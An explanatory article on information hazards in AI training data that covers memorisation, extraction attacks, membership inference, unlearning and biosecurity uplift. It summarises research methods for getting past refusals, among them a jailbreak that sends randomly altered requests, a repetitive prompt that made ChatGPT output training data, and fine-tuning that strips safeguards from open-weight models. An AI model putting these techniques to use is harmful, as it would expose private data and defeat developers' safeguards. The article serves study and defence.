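# Information hazards in AI training data: private data, weapons-related knowledge, and how filtering and unlearning remove them

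## What makes training data hazardous

Developers train AI models on very large collections of web pages, books, computer code and, for some scientific models, protein and genome sequences. Most of this material is harmless, but some of it is true information that can hurt people once a model repeats it or helps someone apply it. This includes private or secret data, such as home addresses and passwords, and biological and chemical knowledge that could help somebody build a weapon. Developers can try to remove such material before training, confine it to a part of the model that they can later detach, or change the finished model so that it no longer holds the information. Which of these methods might work depends on the information and on how training stores it in the model.

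The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for a risk that arises because true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, however harmful. A chatbot that gives out someone's real address can therefore create an information hazard, while one that invents an address does not.

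Bostrom sorted these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. Four of the forms matter for training data:

- A data hazard comes from specific details. The four digits that open a bicycle lock are an example.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea without the details. Once a pupil hears that the school's vending machine has a trick to it, finding the trick may take only an afternoon.
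- An attention hazard comes from pointing at something already public. Every map of the district shows the quiet bathing spot, but it fills with visitors only after a newspaper writes about it.
- A template hazard comes from an example that people copy. A boy watches his older brother talk his way out of homework and picks up the manner without any explanation.

People often use the term "information hazard" too narrowly or too broadly. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis explains that the harm can fall on people other than the one who learns the information, and that a whole field such as biology is not an information hazard merely because something in it might turn out to be dangerous. Bostrom also thought that the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, since the benefits of the information may far outweigh its harms. Anyone who wants to remove material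 from a model therefore has to show that the benefits of removing it outweigh the benefits lost.

*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) applied Bostrom's term "information hazard" to language models, mainly for private data and trade secrets. One of its examples is ScatterLab's chatbot Lee Luda, which gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (Millière, 2025) uses the term for expert knowledge of biology, chemistry and weapons. Both uses fit Bostrom's definition, but the material to remove is quite different in each case.

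### How training puts information into a model

A language model is a neural network, which passes numbers through layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a strength, called a weight, and the weights store what the model has learned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides building a model into stages, beginning with collecting and cleaning data.

Software then cuts the text into tokens, the words or parts of words that the model reads and predicts. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model receives a run of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_i$ and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training algorithm compares this guess with the token that really follows and shifts the weights slightly, so that the right token would have been more probable. Over the whole training set it tries to make this sum as small as possible:

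$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(t_{i+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights. Training runs over billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months. The formula applies in the same way to a phone number and a line of verse. Training tends to build any pattern that helps predict the text into the weights, and predicting a chemistry textbook well requires something that works like knowledge of chemistry.

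Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever document it receives. Developers then fine-tune it, training it further on a smaller dataset so that it follows instructions and declines harmful requests. Millière argues that fine-tuning gives the model only shallow dispositions. A model that refuses to explain something may still contain all the knowledge needed to explain it.

One weight in a model contributes to a vast number of predictions, and one fact may depend on a great many weights, so a model has no equivalent of a database row that an administrator can delete. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, conclude that there is no way to cleanly find and delete a single training example in a model's weights. Developers can search the training set and delete items from it before training. After training, the reliable way to remove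 an item is to delete it from the data and train a new model. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Private records and dangerous knowledge

Private records are personal data, which is information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. A record may appear on a single web page, and a developer who knows about it can identify the exact text and where it appears. If a model memorises the record, meaning that its weights encode the text well enough for the model to reproduce it, the harm falls on the person the record describes.

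Weapons-related knowledge is scattered across textbooks, research papers and discussions. Deleting any one source changes little, because the others contain much the same information. The people this knowledge endangers are third parties who don't appear in the data. It is also dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful purposes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a system that improves chemical synthesis, which may help make both medicines and toxic substances. *BioTIER* (2026), a test of which biological questions models refuse, starts from the same overlap, because a model that refuses broad categories of biology questions also turns away researchers.

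Passwords and cryptographic keys resemble both private data and weapons knowledge. A password is an exact string that may occur only once, like a phone number, but its harm, like that of weapons knowledge, comes mainly from what it lets somebody do. A leaked key is a good example of what Bostrom calls an enemy hazard, which he illustrates with a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home. The owner can replace a leaked password or key, a remedy that doesn't exist for a leaked medical history or weapons knowledge.

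Why this decides the choice of technique becomes clearer with a little notation. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, start from the model one would like to end up with. Let $D$ be the training set and $A(D)$ the model that results from training on it. Let $S$ be the forget set, the examples that a developer wants to remove. For a private record the ideal result is

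$$A(D \setminus S),$$

the model that training would have produced without those examples. For a dangerous subject the ideal is

$$A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}}),$$

where $S^{\text{full}}$ contains every example in the data that conveys the subject. The forget set $S$ is then only the sample that somebody managed to collect.

Triantafillou and colleagues use shapes to illustrate why removing examples from training data doesn't always remove what a model can learn from them. A model trains on many circles and a few stars, and the forget set, the data to be removed, contains two of the circles and one star. If the developer retrains without those three, the model fails on the star but still gets the two circles right, because it can learn from the many circles that remain. Similarly, removing the few documents that contain a phone number keeps a model from learning it, but a model trained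 without some microbiology documents can still learn the subject from the rest.

So a method can match $A(D \setminus S)$ perfectly and still leave the model's knowledge of a dangerous subject almost intact. Triantafillou and colleagues point to experiments on corrupted training data in which algorithms designed for a complete forget set failed badly when the forget set held only part of the corrupted data. Membership inference, which tests whether a given record was in the training data, is a sensible way to check that a private record has been removed. With weapons knowledge, however, it could find no trace of the forget set while the model still answered questions about the subject. Differential privacy, a mathematical bound on how much any one record can change what training produces, has a similar limitation. A model trained under a strict bound has almost nothing from any single record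 to remove, but it may still know the subject thoroughly.

A developer can search for private strings and mask them one at a time. Removing dangerous knowledge requires judging whole documents, or using a method that generalises from a sample of the subject to the rest of it, and either approach may also remove ordinary science. The terminology obscures this difference because many papers use "unlearning" for removing both given examples and whole subjects. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of given examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole subject, while Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve "machine unlearning" for the removal of given examples.

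Private data can be hard to delimit. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures or pictures where the person stands in the background. They also describe a model that retains no records of a certain person but was trained on data about similar people. A user who supplies that person's address and a few other details might still get a correct guess about their health, because the model can infer it from general patterns that remain after the person's records are deleted.

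### What a model adds to public information

Much of the weapons-related material in training data is already in libraries or on the web, so it is unclear how much harm a model does by repeating it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) frames this in terms of marginal risk, which is very small when a model merely replicates what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. This seems right for a fact that anyone can find with one search.

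The argument that public information can do no further harm is less convincing when the information is scattered or hard to follow. Bostrom called it a mistake, because someone who wants to cause damage has countless possible methods to choose from and gains a lot from having the promising ones picked out. A language model can pick them out. Millière adds that it can retrieve knowledge that is accessible but difficult to find, explain it, and apply it to details the user supplies. Unlike a textbook, it can also answer follow-up questions. According to *No More, No Less* (2026), the main risk is this step-by-step explanation, which removes the need for an education in the subject. The paper weakens its case somewhat by stating that access to such information used to be "highly safeguarded", after conceding that the information clearly exists elsewhere.

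Similarly, facts about a person that are each public and dull can make the person easy to find once a system gathers them. Bostrom worried about large stores of emails and search queries because a later government could mine them to identify opponents.

How much all this helps a real attacker has to be measured. Researchers use the term uplift for the ability a person gains from a model, compared with the same person without it. Making a weapon takes more than an explanation. The *International AI Safety Report* leaves open how much material barriers still hold people back, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says the distinctive danger comes from systems that combine knowledge with planning, purchasing and laboratory work. It also warns that too much secrecy can obstruct public-health preparedness and safety research.

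### From web page to answer

Suppose a village choir once put its secretary's private phone number on its website. A model trained on that page could later show the number to a stranger, and developers can try to prevent this at each stage of the process.

| Stage | What happens to the number | What developers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | A program copies the choir's page into the training set | Delete the page or mask the digits (filtering) |
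| Pretraining | The model predicts the digits, and each error shifts the weights | Steer those changes into a part of the model that they can detach |
| After training | The weights encode the number, with no separate entry for it | Change the weights to remove it (unlearning), or train the model to refuse |
| Use | Someone asks for the number and the model outputs it | Block the answer with a filter |

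Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression, and the table includes methods of both kinds. Refusal training and output filters suppress the phone number, keeping it from the user but leaving it in the weights. A filter may even need its own copy of the number to recognise it. Deleting the page from the training data comes closest to removal but doesn't guarantee it, because a model that has learned what phone numbers look like could still produce this one.

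Weapons-related knowledge passes through the same stages, but it is spread across thousands of pages instead of one, and many of those pages are ordinary science. Models of biological sequences have a similar problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Cleaning the training data cannot remove all of the risk at the last stage, because, as Tse and colleagues note, a model that lacks a piece of knowledge can still use it if the user or a search tool supplies the relevant document.

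### Closed and open-weight release

The weights of a closed model stay on computers that the developer controls, and people send the model text through a website or a programming interface. The developer can watch for abuse, filter answers, close accounts and repair the model later. Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer permanently loses all of those controls. Tse and colleagues observe that a company can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards.

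The difference between removing hazardous information and suppressing it matters most for open-weight models. Anyone running a downloaded model can switch off an external filter and undo the model's refusals almost as easily. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, that a few dozen training examples can remove such safeguards within minutes. One skilled person can do this and post the result for everyone else. Any hazardous information in the weights is then accessible, so *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats the choice of training data as a key way to make models safe even after tampering. The problem is fairly urgent because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

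*The Open-Weight Paradox* uses the same weakness to argue against restricting open models. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models, and researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way. That is a good reason to care about what closed models contain too, but the two situations still differ because a company that hosts the fine-tuning can inspect the customer's data and withdraw the service.

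Open weights have advantages, including for privacy. A hospital, for example, can run a downloaded model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone. Developers therefore look for compromises. Z.AI, the Chinese company that wrote the framework with the organisation Concordia AI, released its GLM-5.3 model in steps in 2026. Vetted security partners tested it first, then the company widened access through an interface, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This schedule gives developers time to find and act on problems before they publish the weights, which also releases any hazardous information the weights contain.

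## How models memorise training text and how it leaks

A phone number stored in a model's weights does no harm until the model outputs it, and most of what a model stores is never output. Researchers therefore use separate terms for storing text and leaking it. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) say that a model has memorised a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct an exact or nearly exact copy of a substantial part of it from the model. Extraction is when a user deliberately makes the model generate such a copy. Regurgitation is when the model generates one regardless of the user's intent, so a person who asks an innocent question may receive a stranger's address. Membership inference is inferring whether a model trained on a particular record, which doesn't require a copy of the record.

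Memorisation happens during training, and regurgitation only reveals it. In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft, and showed GPT-4 continuing its articles for hundreds of words with a few changes. OpenAI answered that the newspaper had manipulated the model with atypical prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick must infringe copyright too, since anyone who measures its length finely enough and turns the digits into letters can read the day's front page. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that training put the articles into the model, which could output them for any user with some probability. As the joke suggests, though, output is weak evidence of what a model has stored if the prompt has to supply most of the text. Some published extraction results have this flaw.

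### Testing for a memorised passage

How worrying a memorised string is depends partly on how many documents contain it. A string $s$ is "k-eidetic memorised" if one can extract it from the model and it appears in at most $k$ examples of the training data $X$:

$$|\{x \in X : s \subset x\}| \le k$$

A common word has a very high $k$, and memorising it is not a concern. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) contrasts such a word with a name and phone number that occur in only a few documents. The village choir's phone number, which appeared on a single page, would have $k = 1$.

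Researchers mostly use the prefix test to find out whether a string can be extracted from a model. They give the model the beginning of a passage from its training data (the prefix) and check whether it continues with exactly the words that followed (the suffix). Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, illustrate the test with the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". If the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is" is "555-6789", the number is extractable with four words of context. The suffix is usually 50 tokens long, a few dozen words, because a model is very unlikely to produce that much exact text by chance.

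The test usually uses greedy decoding, where the model always outputs the most probable next token, so each passage either passes or fails. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, show that this can miss memorised text. In one of their examples, an open model called Pythia 12B reproduced the first 36 tokens of a suffix, but the correct next token was only the second most probable, so greedy decoding picked the wrong one and the output diverged from the training text. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. With that kind of sampling, the same prompt produced the whole suffix 16.2% of the time, so a user would need about six tries to get it.

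Hayes and colleagues therefore measure the probability of extraction. For a prefix $p$ and a suffix with tokens $s_1, \dots, s_m$, the probability that one query yields the whole suffix is

$$q = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(s_i \mid p, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}).$$

A tester with access to these probabilities can feed the real passage through the model once and multiply them, without generating anything. The probability that a query fails is $1-q$, and the probability that $n$ independent queries all fail is $(1-q)^n$. So the probability of getting the passage at least once is

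$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$. A passage that appears on average once in 100 queries therefore has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in any 100 queries. A 95% chance requires $n \ge \log(0.05)/\log(0.99)$, or at least 299 queries.

The formula counts a success even if 99 of the 100 answers are wrong, but the right answer only helps an attacker who can recognise it. Hayes and colleagues point out that this is often possible with personal data, since an attacker can check a phone number or a credit card number outside the model.

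They applied the method to 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the Pile, the public 825-gigabyte text dataset used to train the Pythia models. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the emails' suffixes from the Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights, while the rate with unlimited queries was 9.04%. For the model with 12 billion weights, the rates were 3.07% and 16.07%. Greedy decoding underestimates extraction when queries are unlimited, but overestimates it when they are few. For the smaller model, it takes more than 169 queries per passage before the share of suffixes extracted with 99.9% certainty matches the greedy rate. Limiting the number of queries per user therefore gives some protection.

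### Repetition, size and context

A passage that occurs 500 times in the training data shifts the model's weights in much the same direction each time, while later training can partly undo the single shift from a passage that occurs once. Carlini and colleagues measured the effect of repetition on the GPT-Neo models, which also trained on the Pile, using groups of 1,000 passages that occurred between 2 and 900 times. The share they could extract rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of copies. They could also extract some passages with only a few copies, so removing duplicates from the data reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it.

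Larger models memorise more, probably because they have more weights to spare for details that help with only one passage. In the same experiment, a tenfold increase in size raised the extractable share by 19 percentage points. To test whether larger models were just better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to the GPT-2 models, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. These shares are high because the researchers deliberately included many duplicated passages in the sample. They estimate that the GPT-J model, which has 6 billion weights, memorised at least 1% of the Pile as a whole.

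A longer prompt raises the share of memorised text that a test can find, although it doesn't change what the model has stored. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33% of their passages from the 6-billion-weight model with 50 tokens of context and 65% with 450. The words "call our secretary on" could come from thousands of websites, so the model may need more of the choir's contact page before it produces the right number. *Shared Path* (2025) reports the same pattern in multilingual models with prompts of 35, 85 and 135 tokens. Larger models in that study also generally memorised more, although the largest model in one family memorised less than a smaller one. A privacy auditor who tries only short prompts and finds nothing may therefore have missed passages that a longer prompt would extract.

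Chatbots often add other documents, such as search results, to the prompt. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes training data harder to extract. It used 50,000 web passages and three models, with no extra document, a relevant one or an irrelevant one in front of the prefix. Strongly memorised passages stayed extractable in all three cases. Among borderline passages, more stopped being extractable than became extractable. The threshold for counting a passage as extractable was very low, though. A passage right at the threshold has a probability of about one in nine million per query, so even 100,000 queries would have only about a 1% chance of producing it.

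### From GPT-2 to whole books

The first well-known extraction of training data from a large language model was in 2021, when Nicholas Carlini and others generated large amounts of text with GPT-2 and searched it for memorised examples. They identified about 600, some with phone numbers and other personal details. These were a tiny part of the 40-gigabyte training set, but the count included only what they found by hand. In 2023 Milad Nasr and others showed that ChatGPT's safety training had hidden its memorised text without removing it. A simple repetitive prompt made the chatbot drop its usual behaviour and output training data verbatim, and the longest passage was slightly over 4,000 characters.

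Later work extracted much longer passages. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 13 open-weight models and recovered substantial parts of at least some books. The researchers could get Llama 3.1 70B to generate an entire Harry Potter novel almost word for word from a short opening prompt. This was a base model with no refusal training or filter.

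Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, then tried commercial chatbots that have both. In August and September 2025 they asked four models to continue the opening of a book and, if this worked, kept asking for more. Two of the models declined at first, so the researchers used a known jailbreak, a way of getting round refusals, which here meant sending many randomly altered versions of the request until one succeeded. They counted only text in the right order and in nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words. The results for the first Harry Potter novel were:

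| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest nearly exact stretch | Jailbreak needed | Cost of the continuation run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes | $1.37 |

This book was an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books they already knew Llama had memorised heavily, yet most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. They extracted almost the full text of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two of them still in copyright. As a control, they tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and no model could continue even its opening.

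The researchers warn against using the table to rank the companies, because they tuned the settings separately for each model and report single runs. GPT-4.1's low figure, for example, understates how much the model memorised, because it refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more of the text, so at least part of the later chapters was in the weights.

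Ahmed and colleagues notified the companies in September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. The procedure still worked on some of the systems after those 90 days. All four models date from 2025, and the experiment didn't measure how much their successors leak. It does show that refusal training and output filters had not solved the problem for commercial models.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

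A model that reproduces a training passage may have memorised it, guessed it or copied it from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue that a high success rate on training text is weak evidence of memorisation unless it is compared with the rate on similar text that the model was not trained on. In their simplest example, a good chatbot told to repeat a sentence does so almost perfectly, whether or not the sentence was in its training data.

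Published methods can fail in the same way. One searches for an odd-looking prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorised if the prompt is shorter. On Llama 2 13B, it succeeds with a famous saying of the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues got it to succeed equally well with a remark the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

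Their own test has four steps:

1. Choose the passages to test, which are known or suspected training text.
2. Collect control passages of the same kind and length that the model cannot have seen, such as Wikipedia entries from after its training ended.
3. Score both groups with exactly the same extraction method.
4. Claim memorisation only for a passage that scores higher than nearly all the controls.

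For a passage $s$ and $N$ controls, the test computes

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls that score at least as high as } s}{N+1}.$$

Suppose there are 99 controls and none of them scores as high as the passage. Then $\hat{p}(s) = 1/100$. If the controls are comparable to the passage, an unseen passage is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 100, so it would come top only 1% of the time. Labelling passages as memorised only when $\hat{p}(s) \le 0.01$ will therefore mislabel an unseen passage at most 1% of the time. A passage with a higher $\hat{p}(s)$ may still be memorised.

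Cooper and colleagues ran the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from afterwards. With 10-token suffixes, the model correctly completed 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single unseen passage behind the 0.04% turned out to have been in the training data. The older convention of using 50 tokens was therefore reliable in this test.

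They also tested four whole books on Llama 3.1 70B, pairing each with a newer, unseen book by the same author. *The Hunger Games* was paired with *Sunrise on the Reaping*, after they removed the later novel's quotations from Edgar Allan Poe, which the model had certainly seen. They used the highest score in the unseen book as the memorisation threshold for the older one. These thresholds were very low, between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$ per 50-token suffix. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* but almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

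A $10^{-21}$ probability of generating a passage can be good evidence that a model has memorised it and still pose no practical danger. Someone would need about $3 \times 10^{21}$ queries for a 95% chance of getting the passage, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries a second. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorization" for text that passes the comparison and that a realistic number of queries would almost certainly produce. If 100,000 queries is realistic, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* meets this definition.

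This changes how to read the earlier numbers. For example, Hayes and colleagues found a rate of 9.04% with unlimited queries, but 4.4% for the same model with 500,000 queries per passage and a 90% chance of success, so roughly half of the higher figure is out of reach for any ordinary attacker. They also tested unseen emails, and the model reproduced only 0.3% of them under those conditions. But these emails came from a collection for testing spam filters and probably did not closely match Enron's office mail. The GPT-2 check by Carlini and colleagues used a different model on the same text, so it tested something slightly different. Neither result looks wrong to me under the new standard, but both could be calibrated more exactly.

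By this standard, the evidence in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) is much weaker. The researchers fine-tuned commercial models and reported that they could then reproduce up to 85–90% of some copyrighted books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts any match of five or more words. The prompts contained detailed summaries of the book's passages, and the researchers generated 100 attempts for each passage, so they were searching about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. A phrase like "two cups on the table" will turn up somewhere in that much text. The researchers removed five-word overlaps with the prompt, but they ran no control using books the models had not seen. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, of hundreds of words in a row, are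 genuine, and thinks it plausible that fine-tuning can uncover a great deal of memorised text. Cooper is an author of most of the competing studies and so is not neutral, but the missing control is a real gap in the evidence.

Models can complete text that was never in their training data, but mostly when the text is short and predictable or when the data contained a near-copy. The comparison also shows why such completions are not a reason to dismiss extraction altogether.

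### What leaks about people

Contact details are easier to study than most personal data because they have a recognisable form. In *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*, Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) took web pages from the Pile that contained 9,005 Twitter handles, 4,695 email addresses and 3,000 phone numbers. They gave seven open-weight models the 200 tokens before each item and checked whether the model produced the correct item next. They then repeated the test with the same passages translated into French, Italian, Spanish and German. They searched the web for a sample of the translations and found no copies, so the models had probably never seen the translated passages.

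The table shows two of the models. GPT-J was trained mainly on English, and Llama 3.2 3B on many languages. The English columns give the share of all test items that leaked, and the Italian columns compare the number of leaks in Italian with the number in English.

| Item | GPT-J 6B, English | GPT-J 6B, Italian relative to English | Llama 3.2 3B, English | Llama 3.2 3B, Italian relative to English |
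|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handles | 11.3% | 44.1% | 6.1% | 91.4% |
| Email addresses | 15.5% | 15.7% | 7.0% | 58.4% |
| Phone numbers | 16.5% | 3.2% | 12.9% | 26.5% |

When prompted in English, five of the seven models in Nazare and colleagues' study leaked phone numbers at the highest rate, measured as a share of the items tested. The paper says that Twitter handles leak at the highest rates and phone numbers at the lowest, which is true of the raw counts, but the test set has three times as many handles as phone numbers.

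When prompts are translated, phone numbers leak much less often than other contact details. Nazare and colleagues attribute the transfer between languages to shared internal representations, since a passage and its faithful translation produce similar activity in the middle layers of the multilingual models. This would explain why translation reduces leaks less in Llama than in GPT-J. Guessing may also explain part of the transfer. A model that reads a person's name and employer in Italian can often guess a likely email address or handle, but nothing in the text reveals a phone number. The leak counts have no baseline for contact details absent from the training data, so we can't tell how much of the transfer is guesswork.

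A privacy test in English alone can miss leaks in other languages, and a filter that only recognises English requests would be easy to avoid. The wording of the prompt matters even more than its language. When the researchers paraphrased the English passages, the leaks of handles and email addresses fell to between a quarter and a third of the original number, and paraphrasing in another language reduced them to about a tenth. An attack therefore works best with the original text from right next to the phone number, but someone who has that text can often read the number there. The attack is most useful when the page has since disappeared or its owner has removed the number.

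How much a model leaks also depends on its design. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, studied diffusion models, which fill in hidden words over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. In comparable prefix tests, these models leaked substantially less personal data than ordinary language models. They leaked more when they filled in fewer words per round, which also makes them work more like ordinary models.

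Leaks of names and medical records are harder to measure. The prompt usually contains the name already, and the harm comes from what the model links to it. A model can reveal a diagnosis in any wording, so a test that looks for an exact copy of a doctor's letter would miss the leak if the model paraphrased it. Nazare and colleagues didn't test medical data, so their rates shouldn't be applied to it. Phone numbers also tend to appear on public pages, whereas most medical records never reach the web. The greater danger is probably a hospital or company fine-tuning a model on its own patient notes, because the collection is small and training may go over each note several times.

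### Leaks without an attack

Extraction studies measure what a determined person can get out of a model. Most people are not trying to get anything out, and for them the better question is how often a model regurgitates training text on its own. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, compared the two situations in three base models whose complete training data is public: Comma, a Danish-English model built on it, and OLMo 3 32B. They indexed the training data, up to about 6 trillion tokens, and searched it for every passage the models produced. They generated 10,000 texts for each type of prompt and counted those that shared at least 50 consecutive tokens with the training data:

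| Prompt | Texts with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| Everyday sentences | 0.4–0.9% |
| Sentences from sources similar to the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document (the attack) | 9.0–13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The models leaked far less when given ordinary sentences than under attack. Surprisingly, OLMo 3 (last row) produced long pieces of training text in 41.4% of cases when given only the marker that starts a document. Most of this was harmless material that occurs many times in the data, such as software licences and coding exercises. But repetition doesn't explain all of it. When Barmina and colleagues counted only passages that occur once in the training data, Comma still produced them in 6.6% of texts without a prompt and in 5.1% under attack.

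The model continued with the true next 50 tokens of the document it had been given in only 1.0–2.2% of cases. Most of the long matches came from other documents. An attacker who wants one particular record will therefore succeed much less often than the attack figures of 9.0–13.6% suggest. A test that looks only for that record also misses most of what the model leaks.

Further training removed little of the memorised text. The Danish-English model was trained further from Comma on a mixture that was two-thirds Danish. Under attack, the rate of long matches with Comma's English data fell only from 13.6% to 11.4%.

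The 41.4% rate mostly concerns people who run base models themselves, because hardly anyone sends a chatbot an empty prompt. Barmina and colleagues didn't test chatbots, and fine-tuning could change the rates in either direction. They also used everyday sentences rather than real user requests, and a request that mentions a document's title or author might well produce more copied text. Even a rate of 0.4% would mean four long copied passages in every thousand answers, which isn't negligible for a service with millions of users, although most of the passages would probably be boilerplate rather than somebody's address.

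### Membership inference

If a model has reproduced a long and unusual passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training data. Membership inference tries to reach the same conclusion without the passage coming out. The basic idea is that training makes a model less surprised by the text it has seen, so the attacker checks how probable the model finds a record. Since plain, common sentences are probable anyway, better attacks correct for this. One of the strongest estimates how models behave when they have trained on the record and when they haven't, and compares

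$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{observed score} \mid \text{record in the training data})}{P(\text{observed score} \mid \text{record not in the training data})}.$$

A value well above 1 suggests that the record was in the training data. To estimate the two probabilities, the attacker usually trains other models with and without such records, which takes a lot of computation when the models are large.

These attacks are weak on large language models. Such models are trained on most documents only once or a few times, among trillions of tokens, so a single document has very little effect on the model. Al Sahili and colleagues describe a benchmark that took both its training texts and its unseen texts from the Pile, on which existing attacks often did little better than random guessing. Other studies had reported much better results, but several had used older articles as the training texts and newer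 ones as the unseen texts. A program that only counted words, without using the model, could separate the two groups almost perfectly. The attacks had apparently learned to tell old articles from new ones, which is the same problem as in an extraction test with badly matched controls.

Some records can be identified as training data. A strong membership inference attack had some success on models of up to a billion weights, though much less when the model had seen each text only once. The records it detected weren't necessarily ones that could be extracted, so testing a model for extraction doesn't show whether it is safe from membership inference, or the reverse.

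Al Sahili and colleagues also tested whether membership inference could help extract training text. On a benchmark made for extraction attacks, they had a model with 1.3 billion weights write 20 possible continuations for each of 1,000 training passages, then used different membership scores to choose the likeliest one. Choosing the continuation to which the model gave the highest probability was right up to 50.7% of the time. More elaborate scores improved on this slightly at best, and some did worse. Changing how the candidates were generated made a bigger difference, with results ranging from 38.8% to 50.7%.

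Whether it matters to a person that their data was in a training set depends on the dataset. Learning that somebody's blog was in a general web crawl reveals almost nothing, since nearly any public page might be in one. But if an addiction clinic fine-tunes a model on its patients' notes, anyone who can show that a certain person's notes were included learns that this person was a patient there, even if the model never outputs any of the notes. The same applies to models trained on asylum applications or complaints to a helpline. Membership inference attacks are also more likely to succeed on these datasets, because they are small and developers often train on them several times. Differential privacy directly limits this kind of inference.

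Membership inference can also help people who suspect that a company used their records without permission, since they have few other ways to check from outside. For large models, however, today's attacks are too unreliable to settle the question, and a negative result doesn't show that the record was absent.

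## Biological and chemical knowledge in models and the help it gives

Researchers can test whether a model leaks a phone number by comparing its output with the original. Weapons-related knowledge has no single correct wording, and a model can explain a technique without repeating any sentence from its training data. Researchers therefore usually measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

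To measure how much a model helps people with a task, researchers can divide similar people at random into two groups and give only one group the model. They compare groups because the same person can't attempt a task for the first time both with and without the model. If a share $p_1$ succeeds with the model and a share $p_0$ without it, researchers can report the difference $p_1 - p_0$ or the ratio $p_1/p_0$. For example, if 2% of beginners succeed alone and 6% succeed with a model, the model triples the success rate, but only four more people in every hundred succeed.

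How much a model helps depends heavily on who uses it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* predicts that people acting alone will gain mainly information and troubleshooting help, and will still be short of expertise and practical ability. An organised group can pool skills and equipment, so it may be able to do more with the same information. A state programme already employs specialists, so it gains less in relative terms, although a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

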